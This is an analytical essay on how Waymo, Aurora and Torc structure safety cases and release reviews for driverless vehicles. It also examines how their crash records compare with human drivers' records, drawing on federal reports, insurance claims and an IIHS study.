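The four distinctions other than severity give 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. The collision avoidance tests in the previous section cover only one, since they measure how well a fully working car avoids collisions, on average, in conflicts that others start. Waymo needs other methods for the rest. Its diagrams also mark where a method gives only weak evidence, as these tests do for the most severe injuries. The diagrams are a practical way to look for missing criteria, but they can't show a gap that none of the five distinctions separates out, such as poor performance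 in fog.

The credibility of the evidence depends on coverage and confidence. Confidence depends partly on technical rigour, meaning how soundly engineers produced the result, and partly on whether people apply the method consistently. The company uses internal audits and self-assessments to check that its staff do what the safety case describes.

These headings cover most of what an assessor should ask, but none is specifically about whether an unsafe release would have produced different results. An assessor could raise that question when judging whether a criterion is reasonable, but could also approve a well-run test with a sensible target that almost any release would pass.

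*Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2026) added a way to score individual claims. Each claim gets one score for procedural support, which shows that the company has specified a process, and another for implementation support, which shows that people followed it. For the foggy recordings, a written rule against using them in training would be procedural support, and access logs showing that nobody used them for R would be implementation support. The assessors score the state of the evidence separately. Schnelle and colleagues describe the scoring as a starting point for a full Case Credibility Assessment, and Waymo uses it mainly for internal decisions about what to improve.

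### A claim about release R

Waymo's safety case has a branch for each acceptance criterion. The top claim in each branch is that the criterion explicitly tests how the car will perform without a driver in a given context. Two subclaims support it: that the criterion is reasonable, and that the method provides credible evidence that the release meets the criterion.

The safety case breaks these claims down in a table, in ordinary language. It has columns for the context, a reference number, the argument, the evidence, the limitations and the counter-arguments. Suppose R's criterion is a predicted rate of injury crashes at least a fifth below the human rate. The context is 100 taxis running R in city C, without snow. Part of the table might look like this:

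| No. | Argument | Evidence | Limitations | Counter-argument and reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | A margin of a fifth is reasonable because it allows for error in the prediction | Errors in the predictions for earlier releases | Few earlier releases drove far enough to measure the error | Matching human drivers would be enough. Rejected because a small error could then let a worse release pass |
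| 2.1 | The miles used for the prediction represent city C | Miles by district, hour and weather | Very few miles in fog | Only R's own miles should count. Rejected because R has too few to predict injury crashes |
| 2.2 | Simulations of what safety drivers prevented are realistic | Comparisons with track tests | The tests used dummies and few other vehicles | Only real crashes should count. Rejected because safety drivers prevent some |
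| 2.3 | The software in the tests was R | Version records for each test | Map updates continued after the tests | The test team's word is enough. Rejected because nobody else could check it |

Waymo took an older format for claims, arguments and evidence and added the last two columns, for counter-arguments and limitations, to guard against confirmation bias. The limitations are probably more useful to an outside reader because they show where to look first. In the counter-argument column, the company states alternatives to its approach and explains why it rejected them, so every entry favours the company's choice. Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. The template has no column for unanswered defeaters, though a candid author could list them as limitations.

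### The twelve criteria

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, published the twelve criteria that Waymo uses in its readiness reviews:

| Criterion | Mainly judges | What the reviewers ask |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance testing | Product | How does the release compare with a model of an attentive driver when others start a conflict? |
| Predicted collision risk | Product | How does its predicted collision rate, by severity, compare with the human rate? |
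| Impeded progress | Product | How often and for how long does it stop, slow down or get stranded improperly? |
| Rules of the road | Product | Does it follow traffic rules well enough in tests and on the road? |
| Vulnerable road users | Product | How does it behave near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists? |
| High-severity assessment | Product | How does it handle situations that could cause serious injuries? |
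| System safety | Process | Have engineers completed the hazard analyses and acted on them? |
| Cybersecurity | Process | Have they assessed vulnerabilities and dealt with the serious ones? |
| Verification and validation | Process | Which requirements lack a passing test, and how much risk does that leave? |
| Conservative severity estimates | Process | Have they investigated each bug, assuming the worst plausible harm, and settled what to do? |
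| Risk management | Process | Has someone reviewed every significant remaining risk, and is work on it on schedule? |
| Field safety | Process | Can staff detect new dangers in service and restrict or suspend it? |

Favarò and colleagues name four of these as examples of process criteria: system safety, verification and validation, risk management and field safety. Cybersecurity and conservative severity estimates also fit this category, because reviewers mainly check that staff have assessed and handled the problems.

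Predicted collision risk is the measure closest to the company's claim about R in city C. The prediction combines real collisions, simulated ones and near-collisions from testing and earlier operation. Reviewers consider how confident they are in the estimated difference between R and human drivers, and how R behaves in particular kinds of encounter. They also compare R's predicted rate with those of earlier releases and match any change to engineering work the company has tracked. If the rate improved and nobody can identify the work responsible, the improvement may be due to luck or a change in the simulator.

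The criterion for impeded progress partly balances the collision criteria, because a release that stops the car in every uncertain situation could do well in collision tests while leaving cars stationary beside fast traffic. Reviewers look at improper stops near high-speed routes, delays to other vehicles, and cars that staff have to retrieve, and estimate how much these add to the collision rate.

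The high-severity assessment includes conflicts the car itself starts, which the collision avoidance tests leave out. Reviewers also have to judge how many dangerous situations nobody has found yet, and one indicator is how quickly new ones are turning up. I. J. Good, developing an idea of Turing's, showed how to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new kind. If 30 of 1,000 dangerous events are each the only one of their kind, that chance is about 3%. The estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, so a low rate of discovery in city A is poor evidence about city C.

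The process criteria are linked. If R has no passing test for a requirement, engineers assess the resulting risk. If the risk stays above "very low" after countermeasures, it becomes an "escalated issue" with a deadline. The criterion requires that someone review and approve each escalated issue and that the work meet its deadlines. It doesn't require that no issues remain, which is reasonable because no car is free of known faults. But the figures for issues and deadlines will also look good if staff rate the risks too low.

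A failed process criterion is generally stronger evidence than a passed one. Suppose 99% of safe releases reach review with every required analysis complete, and 95% of unsafe ones do too. An assessor who was 50% confident that R is safe should rise only to 51% if R's analyses are all complete, but should drop to about 17% if any are incomplete. Process criteria are therefore more useful for stopping a release than for showing that it is safe.

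### Who approves a release, and on what terms

Waymo often adds a new criterion to its release review for information only. The data may still depend on manual analysis, and nobody may know yet what a normal result looks like. The criterion can become formal after what Favarò and colleagues call a "graduation process". This trial period prevents an immature measure from blocking a good release or approving a bad one. However, the published process sets no time limit, so an inconvenient measure could stay on trial indefinitely. A company could guard against this by recording what each release decision would have been if the trial measures had counted.

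The company sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation cycle. If R's predicted rate of injury crashes is 15% below the human rate and the target was 20% below, R has missed the target. If the reviewers had chosen the target afterwards, they might have found good reasons to accept 15%. Setting it early removes that temptation when they review R, but the company can still lower the target for the next release. An assessor should therefore ask for the dated history of each target as well as its latest value.

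Responsibility for the review has three tiers:

- Each method has an owner, who recommends targets and reports on how the release performed.
- A steering committee of senior technical and management leaders reviews the owners' recommendations and reports. It proposes the targets before the evaluation and drafts the recommendation on approval afterwards.
- A Safety Board approves the targets and decides on the release.

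The owner therefore both recommends the target and reports whether R met it. Perhaps nobody else understands the method as well, but this dual role gives the committee and the board good reason to examine how the owner chose the target.

The board also decides how to deploy the release. It can exclude a difficult condition, such as dense fog, from the operating domain. It can introduce R gradually across the fleet, with extra monitoring during the first weeks. It can cap the total mileage. It can also decide how to divide the miles among cities, because the same operating domain can be harder in one city than in another.

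Suppose the board caps R at one million miles. In city A, which the company knows well, it expects two injury crashes per million miles. In city C, the rate could be anywhere from two to six. If the fleet drives half its miles in each city, the expected number of crashes could be as high as four. With 900,000 miles in A and 100,000 in C, the expected number is at most 2.4.

The company also learns less about city C that way. Even at six crashes per million miles, R would have a 55% chance of driving 100,000 miles there without a crash. The board would need other evidence, such as near-collisions, before it raised the share of miles in C.

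A mileage cap, like a staged launch, limits the total harm from a bad release but not the danger to a cyclist next to one of the cars. Favarò and colleagues treat the cap as a way to control residual risk across the fleet, and it does control the total. A release with twice the crash rate and half the miles would have the same expected number of crashes, however, so an assessor should ask for the risk per mile as well as the total.

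### What outsiders can't check

Waymo's 2025 paper contains no targets. It even uses "X%" for the frequency above which the high-severity assessment prioritizes a situation. For how the company sets some of its targets, it refers to other Waymo publications. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators will have to agree first on which measures to use and then on minimum levels. This is a fair reason for not proposing an industry-wide minimum, but it doesn't explain why Waymo withholds its own targets. Readers who don't know whether the target is 5% or 50% below the human rate can't tell what it means for a release to pass.

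The company combines the twelve results by judgement because, as Favarò and colleagues explain, nobody can yet fully quantify the total risk from such different sources. No criterion formally takes priority over the others, and a finding of unreasonable risk seldom rests on one failed indicator, although single events have blocked entire deployments. In 2023, Waymo's staff wrote that missing a target would delay approval. The two accounts don't make clear whether R could eventually launch with one target still unmet.

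Other companies use judgement too. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of how several companies test their systems, found that they combine requirements, measurements, benchmarks and engineering judgement to decide whether testing is sufficient, with no universal threshold. One participant described staged releases with mileage targets, and another emphasised how hard it is to know when a system has driven enough.

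People who combine results by judgement can easily treat related results as independent. Several of the twelve criteria use simulation. Suppose an unsafe release has a 30% chance of passing each of four such criteria. If the results are independent, its chance of passing all four is 0.8%. If there is also a 10% chance that a simulator error lets it pass all four, the overall chance rises to about 11%. Reviewers can reduce this problem by asking which results would change if the simulator were wrong. Redundant programs that fail on the same inputs create much the same problem.

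The reviewers all work for Waymo. Certified safety experts who neither developed nor ran the methods write the safety case, the owners of the methods check its accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. Favarò and colleagues say this arrangement balances knowledge of outside practice with knowledge of the company, and that separate authors are better placed to find defeaters. That is plausible, and insiders can see records that Waymo would hesitate to show anyone else. But everyone involved depends on the company that wants to launch R. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that well-made arguments do not imply a good driving system.

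### Aurora and Torc

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, organises its safety case differently. Waymo's has a branch for each acceptance criterion, while Aurora starts from the claim that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads" and divides it into five:

- The vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation.
- It is acceptably safe when something fails.
- The company evaluates and resolves potential safety problems that pose an unreasonable risk.
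- The vehicle is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
- The company itself is trustworthy.

A missing method is easier to notice in Aurora's arrangement, because the claim it should support will have no evidence under it. Waymo's arrangement keeps the case closer to the work its staff do, but the company needs a separate check for matters that no method covers. Either arrangement can look complete while the evidence is weak. Aurora has published only the top four levels of its framework, which contain little evidence.

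Aurora selects different claims for different kinds of operation. Aurora (2022) reported about 200 claims for driving with an operator on board, almost 500 for driving without one, and about 550 for driverless trucks that customers own and operate. The case for driving without an operator omits claims about operator training and adds others, such as that the truck can reach a safe stop after a fault. The number of claims reflects the scope of the case, and a case with 500 claims can have less support than one with 200.

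Beuse and Lieu (2023), in *Assurance Through Safety Cases*, describe Aurora's approach from inside the company. They separate claims about the product, the development process and operation on the road, and observe that evidence about the product changes more often than evidence about the process. A company that retrains Q to make R might therefore keep its written procedures, but it would need new test results and new records showing that people followed those procedures for R.

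Aurora deliberately words some of its claims loosely. For example, it claims to continually review "prevailing industry best practices and standards" and document its adherence, but doesn't name any. Beuse and Lieu argue that this lets the company drop an outdated standard without rewriting the argument. It also means an assessor can't judge the claim without seeing which standards Aurora chose and why it left others out.

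Aurora has a firmer rule for launching. According to its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), the company must complete, or "close", its safety case before it operates without a driver. Aurora said in May 2025 that it had closed its case before starting its driverless service. A closed case can still include failed requirements, because Aurora's Safety Review Board may accept the resulting risk if engineers have neither resolved nor reduced it. The board consists of senior leaders and executives, and the release process also considers business and legal risks. An assessor should therefore ask for the list of accepted risks and the reason for each.

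Waymo and Aurora disagree about regulation. Waymo has proposed that American regulators begin by having manufacturers certify their own detailed safety cases. Beuse and Lieu oppose making safety cases mandatory because they fear that companies would then treat them as a formality. They want every developer to share its safety case openly instead. Under a voluntary system, each company would decide how much to share, and Aurora and Waymo have so far published mostly the structure and method of their safety cases.

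Torc, another developer of self-driving trucks, wants ordinary design, implementation and testing to generate the evidence automatically. This should keep the evidence up to date and prevent a last-minute rush to assemble it. But routine work produces evidence about the questions developers already ask, so somebody still has to look for questions they have missed. Torc uses a third party to check completeness, and Aurora hired an outside firm, Edge Case, to review its safety case in 2026.

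### Does a rigorous process make a safer car?

There are good reasons to expect release controls to improve safety, though measuring the effect is much harder. Staff who keep accurate version records are less likely to deploy the wrong software, and reviewers who can stop a launch will presumably stop some bad ones.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation, in which Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of Waymo's reviews from that of its sensors, its software or the absence of drunk driving. To isolate the effect of the reviews, researchers would need to compare Waymo with companies that have similar cars but less rigorous reviews. In 2025, Waymo described itself as the only company operating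 driverless cars at scale in the United States, so there was hardly any company to compare it with.

A rigorous process can also miss a hazard. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on its freeways because of an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). The company connected the stoppage with recent encounters in freeway construction zones. Waymo says it conducts a readiness review before a major expansion such as freeway driving. These reviews may have stopped many other hazards, but a completed review can't settle whether a capability is safe.

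Blocked releases would be more direct evidence. Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked whole deployments and restricted active ones, so the process has at least sometimes changed what reached the road. They don't say how often this happened or how dangerous the blocked releases were. A company could estimate how many crashes a block prevented by continuing to run the blocked release in simulation, or on the road with a safety driver. If blocked releases were no more dangerous than approved ones, the reviews would be delaying releases without improving safety.

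A company can also test how well its reviewers predict. Suppose they predict ten injury crashes for R, and R has 13. If the prediction were accurate, 13 or more crashes would still occur about 21% of the time, so this result shows very little. But suppose they make the same prediction for ten releases in a row, and the total is 130 crashes rather than 100. Accurate predictions would be followed by a total that high only about 0.2% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. The reviewers would have been too optimistic, and the next safety case should allow for that.

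Waymo monitors each rollout partly to see whether the release performs as predicted, so it should have the data to compare its predictions with the outcomes. Neither its 2023 paper nor its 2025 paper includes that comparison.

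## What the crash records of deployed fleets show

Outsiders can compare Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers, though they don't have Waymo's predictions. The comparison is easy to misread because the crashes come from different roads, and companies and human drivers report different crashes under different rules.

### Comparing a fleet with human drivers

If driverless taxis in a city have 20 injury crashes in 10 million miles, their rate is two per million miles. If human drivers there have four per million, the taxis' rate is 50% lower. Most of the work in this comparison is making sure both rates count the same thing.

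A common mistake is to count crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for driverless cars. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, although each driver crashed after 100. A driverless car that travels 100 miles and hits somebody outside its fleet has done as well as each of them, but its crash rate appears twice as high as the human rate of one per 200 miles. According to Waymo, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, lists several published comparisons with this kind of mismatch, including Kalra and Paddock's, which used deaths per mile as its benchmark.

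Reporting rules can distort the comparison even more. Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report crashes with any property damage. In 2021, the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, issued a Standing General Order that required reports of nearly any physical contact. Human drivers in California must report a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than $1,000 of damage. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, not counting those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by even one mile per hour. An amendment in June 2025 raised the federal damage threshold closer to the one for police reports, so report counts from before and after that date aren't comparable either.

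Human drivers also fail to report many crashes. NHTSA estimates that about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Researchers can add an estimate of the missing crashes to the human count, or count only crashes with outcomes that are hard to hide, such as an airbag deployment. The first method relies on a national estimate that may not fit the city being studied, and the second leaves fewer crashes to analyse.

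A fleet's crash rate depends partly on where it drives, because some streets are much more dangerous than others. Scanlon and colleagues report that one company's cars in San Francisco started in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After the commercial launch, the cars spent more time in dense areas, and the human crash rate for the places they drove was over 30% above the county average. A comparison with the county average would have made the early cars look safer than they were and the later ones look more dangerous. Freeways cause a similar problem, and so does the time of day, which researchers often can't correct for because they don't know how many miles people drive at each hour.

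None of these corrections helps if nobody knows how far the fleet drove. The federal order requires companies to report crashes but not mileage. In December 2025, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo wrote that only their own company had published enough data for a rigorous comparison.

*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) makes fifteen recommendations for studies of this kind. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. The recommendations cover the quality of the data and methods, the openness of the reporting, and the interpretation of the results. For instance, researchers who can't remove a bias should test how much it matters or choose the option that makes the automated car look worse. They should also be cautious about using minor crashes to draw conclusions about severe ones.

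The checklist also recommends using crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. An increase of 250,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate when it starts from 250,000, but cuts it by only a quarter when it starts from 750,000. An international standard based partly on the checklist is in preparation. Staff from Waymo, Cruise and Torc helped write the checklist, along with people from universities and insurers, so developers helped set the rules for judging their own fleets.

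### Waymo's record from 7 million to 271 million miles

Waymo's first large comparison covered 7.14 million driverless miles through October 2023. An early abstract of *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) gives 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, which works out to three crashes. Waymo (2023) announced this as an 85% reduction from the human benchmark, and the published paper reports 80%. One more crash would be enough to account for the difference between the two figures.

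The table shows how the estimates became more precise. The intervals for 56.7 million miles are the published ones. The others leave out the uncertainty in the human rate, so they are slightly too narrow.

| Driverless miles | Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million (October 2023) | Any injury | 3 | 20 | 85% (56–97%) |
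| 44 million (December 2024) | Airbag deployment | 13 | 78 | 83% (71–91%) |
| 56.7 million (January 2025) | Injury, at intersections | – | – | 96% (87–99%) |
| 271.3 million (June 2026) | Injury, at intersections | 15 | 404 | 96% (94–98%) |
| 271.3 million (June 2026) | Any injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% (79–85%) |
| 271.3 million (June 2026) | Airbag deployment | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| 271.3 million (June 2026) | Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

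Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reports figures for 44 million miles, all in Phoenix and San Francisco.

By the classical bound, even a fleet with no serious crashes must drive about 14 million miles to show that its rate is below Waymo's current benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. The first study therefore covered too few miles to test for a lower rate of serious injuries.

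*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) took Waymo's crashes from the federal reports and matched the human data to the same kinds of vehicle, road and location. Its 56.7 million miles were enough to show that Waymo's rate was significantly lower for crashes with any injury, an airbag deployment or a suspected serious injury.

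They also divided the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction in the number of crashes was at intersections, where there were 96% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer airbag crashes (76–98%) than for human drivers. Injury crashes were also significantly less frequent for pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, single vehicles and "secondary" crashes, which follow an earlier collision. No type was significantly worse than for human drivers. This is weak reassurance for the rarer types, because a real increase could go undetected among so few crashes. Even at 271 million miles, Waymo's cars had nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment where human drivers would have had 13, and the data are consistent with anything from 68% fewer to 31% more.

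Front-to-rear collisions are the largest remaining source of injuries. Waymo counts 88 of them, nearly half of its injury crashes, against 169 expected from human drivers. This 48% reduction is much smaller than the one at intersections.

The overall injury figure also depends on the correction for unreported human crashes. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from police records, so it raises the benchmark to 3.77 per million miles. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74% lower instead of 82%. The airbag comparison has no such correction and gives a similar result, which is a good reason to trust the general size of the reduction.

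### What insurance claims add

Insurance claims don't depend on the threshold for police reporting. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), in a study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo's cooperation, compared how often other people made liability claims against Waymo's cars and against human drivers, adjusting the human rate by postcode. Waymo reports that its cars had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims over 3.8 million miles.

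A second study by much the same team covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. It added a tougher benchmark of human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better safety equipment. Against that benchmark, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the human-driven cars explains very little of the difference.

Liability claims come closer to measuring the harm a car is responsible for, while crash counts also include harm it failed to avoid. If a driver runs into the back of a stationary taxi, the crash adds to the taxi's count, but the taxi's liability insurer normally pays nothing. Claims data also have weaknesses, because people take months to file claims, and insurers and companies may settle them differently. Still, the claims studies and the crash studies are unlikely to share the same reporting errors,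 and both found large reductions.

### The Insurance Institute's study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety comparison mentioned in the previous section. The study began with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, covering all companies. Merging the many updates and duplicates left 977 incidents. The study excluded 239 of these because the incident wasn't on a public road, wasn't really a crash, or happened while a person was driving, and two more because their descriptions were unusable, which left 736.

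All three authors read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, leaving aside the car's expensive sensors and the company's name on its side. Each answered yes, maybe or no. If at least two agreed, their answer stood, and if all three differed, they discussed the case. They always counted an airbag deployment as reportable, but usually not a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene.

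They judged 80 of the 736 crashes reportable and another 79 possibly reportable, and counted both groups, which made up 22% of the total. Waymo's cars had 89 of these crashes, 64 of them with no human driver. Over the same period, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The figures for human drivers come from police records and official traffic estimates for the same four urban areas, and exclude freeways.

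| Per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower (60–75%) |
| Injury crashes | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower (68–89%) |
| Hits the vehicle in front | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower (63–98%) |
| Another vehicle hits it from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower (65% lower to 3% higher) |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 0.08 | 0.54 | 85% lower (60–94%) |
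| Crashes with cyclists | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19% higher (62% lower to 269% higher) |

The rear-end rows cover two-vehicle crashes, and there were few of them. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front twice, and other vehicles hit them from behind 13 times. The difference for being hit from behind isn't statistically significant. The last row includes only three cyclist crashes, too few to tell a large improvement from a large deterioration. Waymo's own later count is nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with an expected 65.

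#### How much depends on the reading

The 68% depends heavily on judgments about which crashes to count. Waymo's rate would be 83% above the human one if all 372 driverless Waymo crashes in the sample were counted, and 88% below it if only the 25 judged certain to qualify were.

Waymo's rate of reportable crashes would equal the human rate only if 139 of the 308 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged unreportable were in fact reportable. That seems very unlikely, though some of them probably are. To check their judgments, Teoh and colleagues looked for signs of police involvement in the crashes of all companies. They found them in 16% of the crashes they had judged unreportable and 68% of those they had judged reportable. If 16% of Waymo's 308 were reportable, its rate would still be about 44% lower than the human rate.

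*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model with similar instructions to classify the federal descriptions. With the Institute's inclusion criteria, the model classified 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with the Institute's 21.6%. In 46% of the crashes where another field of the report named a police agency, the model's output was "no" and the description never mentioned the police. Relying on the descriptions alone therefore probably undercounts reportable crashes.

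The companies write these descriptions, and their wording can affect which vehicle appears to have struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way from the descriptions. The Institute's 91% figure may have the same problem, because the Institute also used the descriptions to determine which vehicle struck the other.

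So Jang used the recorded contact points instead. Every two-vehicle rear-end collision has one vehicle that strikes and one that is struck, so human drivers as a whole strike and are struck equally often. Driverless cars struck the vehicle in front only 0.12 times for each time another vehicle hit them from behind (0.05–0.23). The Institute counted two crashes of the first kind and 13 of the second, a similar ratio of 0.15. Scanlon and colleagues doubt that such ratios suit automated cars, because their driving style may change how often others run into them. Frequent hard braking, for example, would get them hit more often and make the ratio look better than it should. But the Institute found that others hit Waymo's cars from behind no more often per mile than they hit human drivers, so this probably doesn't explain the low ratio.

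#### How independent it is

Teoh and Kidd of the Institute chose their own human benchmark and decided for themselves which crashes to count, so an error in Waymo's benchmark or adjustments can't have produced their result. But the mileage came from a paper by Waymo's staff, and Waymo wrote the crash reports. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with people from Waymo on the RAVE checklist.

Waymo's 64 crashes would match the human rate only if its cars had driven about 16 million miles instead of the reported 50 million. Waymo would struggle to hide a threefold exaggeration from passengers, insurers and California's regulators. A 10% exaggeration would be much easier to miss, but it would change the result by only about three percentage points. Missing crash reports are a more realistic worry. The law requires these reports, but NHTSA has already had to take action against Cruise for failing to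 report one crash fully. The study is therefore a good independent check on Waymo's analysis but a weaker check on its data.

#### Its limits

The human data cover whole urban areas, which are larger than the areas where Waymo operates. The San Francisco area includes Oakland, for example. Official mileage for Phoenix and San Francisco also changed sharply in 2024, possibly because of an error. Waymo's miles had a different mix of cities from the human miles, but weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove only changes the 68% to 67%.

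Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers varied by city. It was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes in about half a million miles. Teoh and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other companies or future locations, and that a lower crash rate than human drivers doesn't by itself make a fleet safe.

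Teoh and colleagues call their method unsustainable because somebody has to read every incident description, and the number of incidents grows with the fleets. IIHS president David Harkey says the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to mark one main record for each crash, forbid companies to redact whole descriptions, and use the same injury and crash codes as the police. They also want each report to show whether the software, a person in the car or a remote operator was driving just before impact. Above all, they want companies to report mileage by month, place and type of operation.

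Jang describes two further problems with using these records. Waymo lists the operator of its driverless cars as "none", while Cruise lists it as "remote", so a researcher who selects "none" gets almost only Waymo crashes. Towing is also a poor measure of severity. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. The difference is mainly because companies collect cars that can't resume driving themselves, even after minor damage.

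### What the record shows about deaths

Even 270 million miles without a fatal crash would show only, with 95% confidence under the classical bound, that the fatal crash rate is below about 1.1 per 100 million miles. That is roughly the benchmark Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Their benchmark is too strict for this purpose because it counts deaths rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes. It also covers the whole country, including freeways. In the Institute's data, 4,895 drivers were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on ordinary roads in the four urban areas, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

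Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. Its rates imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death through June 2026, so at most three of the crashes it has classified were fatal. A few may be missing, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report. The Institute found no fatal crashes before 2025, but at least one has occurred since. In January 2025, according to an incident tracker by Humanoid Liability, a Tesla going about 95 miles per hour hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo car at a red light, and a man died. The crash counts even though the Waymo car did nothing wrong, because the figures for human drivers include such crashes too.

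The number of fatal crashes, which is most likely between one and three, makes a large difference:

| Waymo's fatal crashes | Highest rate still plausible, per 100 million miles | Chance of so few at the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 6% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 15% |

If Waymo's count is one fatal crash, there is already fairly good evidence that its rate is below the human rate of 2.2, but if the count is three, there isn't. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths and plans to report them separately later.

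A fleet's strong record on serious injuries makes a low death rate more likely, but not certain. The RAVE checklist advises caution about this inference because the causes of mild and severe crashes differ. A car could avoid nearly all ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that kills people.

### Objections to the fleet statistics

#### Many releases in one total

The 271 million miles were driven over years on different software releases, but a safety case concerns one release. Koopman's objection to phased software rollouts also applies to such totals, because a good average over old releases doesn't protect people from a bad new one.

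A bad release also changes the total very little. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week. Suppose a new release drives eight million miles with twice the usual rate of injury crashes. It would add about five crashes to the total, and the overall reduction would fall from 82.2% to 81.7%.

Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total, that studies of earlier safety technology also combined versions, and that its release reviews are meant to judge each new version. Scanlon and colleagues concede that the all-time figure becomes less relevant to current performance as the total grows. They suggest adding other reporting periods, such as a rolling window of recent miles, and choosing them before looking at the results.

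Outsiders can roughly estimate a fleet's recent crash record by subtracting earlier totals from later ones. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gives totals through March 2026, and subtracting them from the June totals leaves about 50 million miles. In those three months, Waymo's cars had roughly 13 crashes with an airbag deployment, where human drivers would have had about 65. That is 80% fewer, close to the long-run figure, so the fleet evidently hadn't become much worse by the spring of 2026. However, even three months may include several software releases.

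#### Remote staff

Waymo's cars can request help from a remote employee in confusing situations. Critics argue that the crash record therefore reflects human help as well as the software's performance. Waymo answers that the employees give the car information and that an outside audit found the remote help programme in line with industry practice.

The objection does little to weaken the claim that the *service* is safe, because the staff are part of the service. It matters more when the company expands. If each employee in city C has to help twice as many cars as before, answers may take longer, and the old crash record would then come from a better-staffed service. A safety case that uses the record should state the staffing level it assumes.

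#### Empty cars

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, while 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the Institute's sample were empty. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so injury counts make its driving look safer than it is.

Empty cars explain some of the difference in injuries, but not all of it. Of the Institute's 33 crashes with people in the Waymo car, 15 caused a known or possible injury, compared with six of the 31 with an empty car. If the empty cars had carried people and their crashes had injured someone as often as those of the occupied cars, the reduction in injury crashes would have been about 74% instead of 81%. Jang compared the share of crashes that injured someone. It was 28% for all driverless cars, 44% for those with people in them and 66% for human drivers, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers.

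Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes are down by as much as injury crashes. This is a strong reply to the objection that empty cars lower the injury count. Some people would also count empty cars as a benefit, since fewer people are at risk, but Teoh and colleagues note that this benefit shrinks if robotaxis add to traffic.

#### Which human drivers

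The usual benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo defends it as a measure of the technology's effect on present-day traffic, but it isn't obvious that a company should get credit for being safer than a drunk driver.

Suppose impaired and distracted driving makes up 10% of human miles and half of human crashes. The remaining drivers would then crash at about 56% of the average rate, and a fleet with a crash rate 82% below the average would still crash 68% less often per mile than these drivers. The real shares are uncertain, and Waymo says nobody has reliable figures for how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

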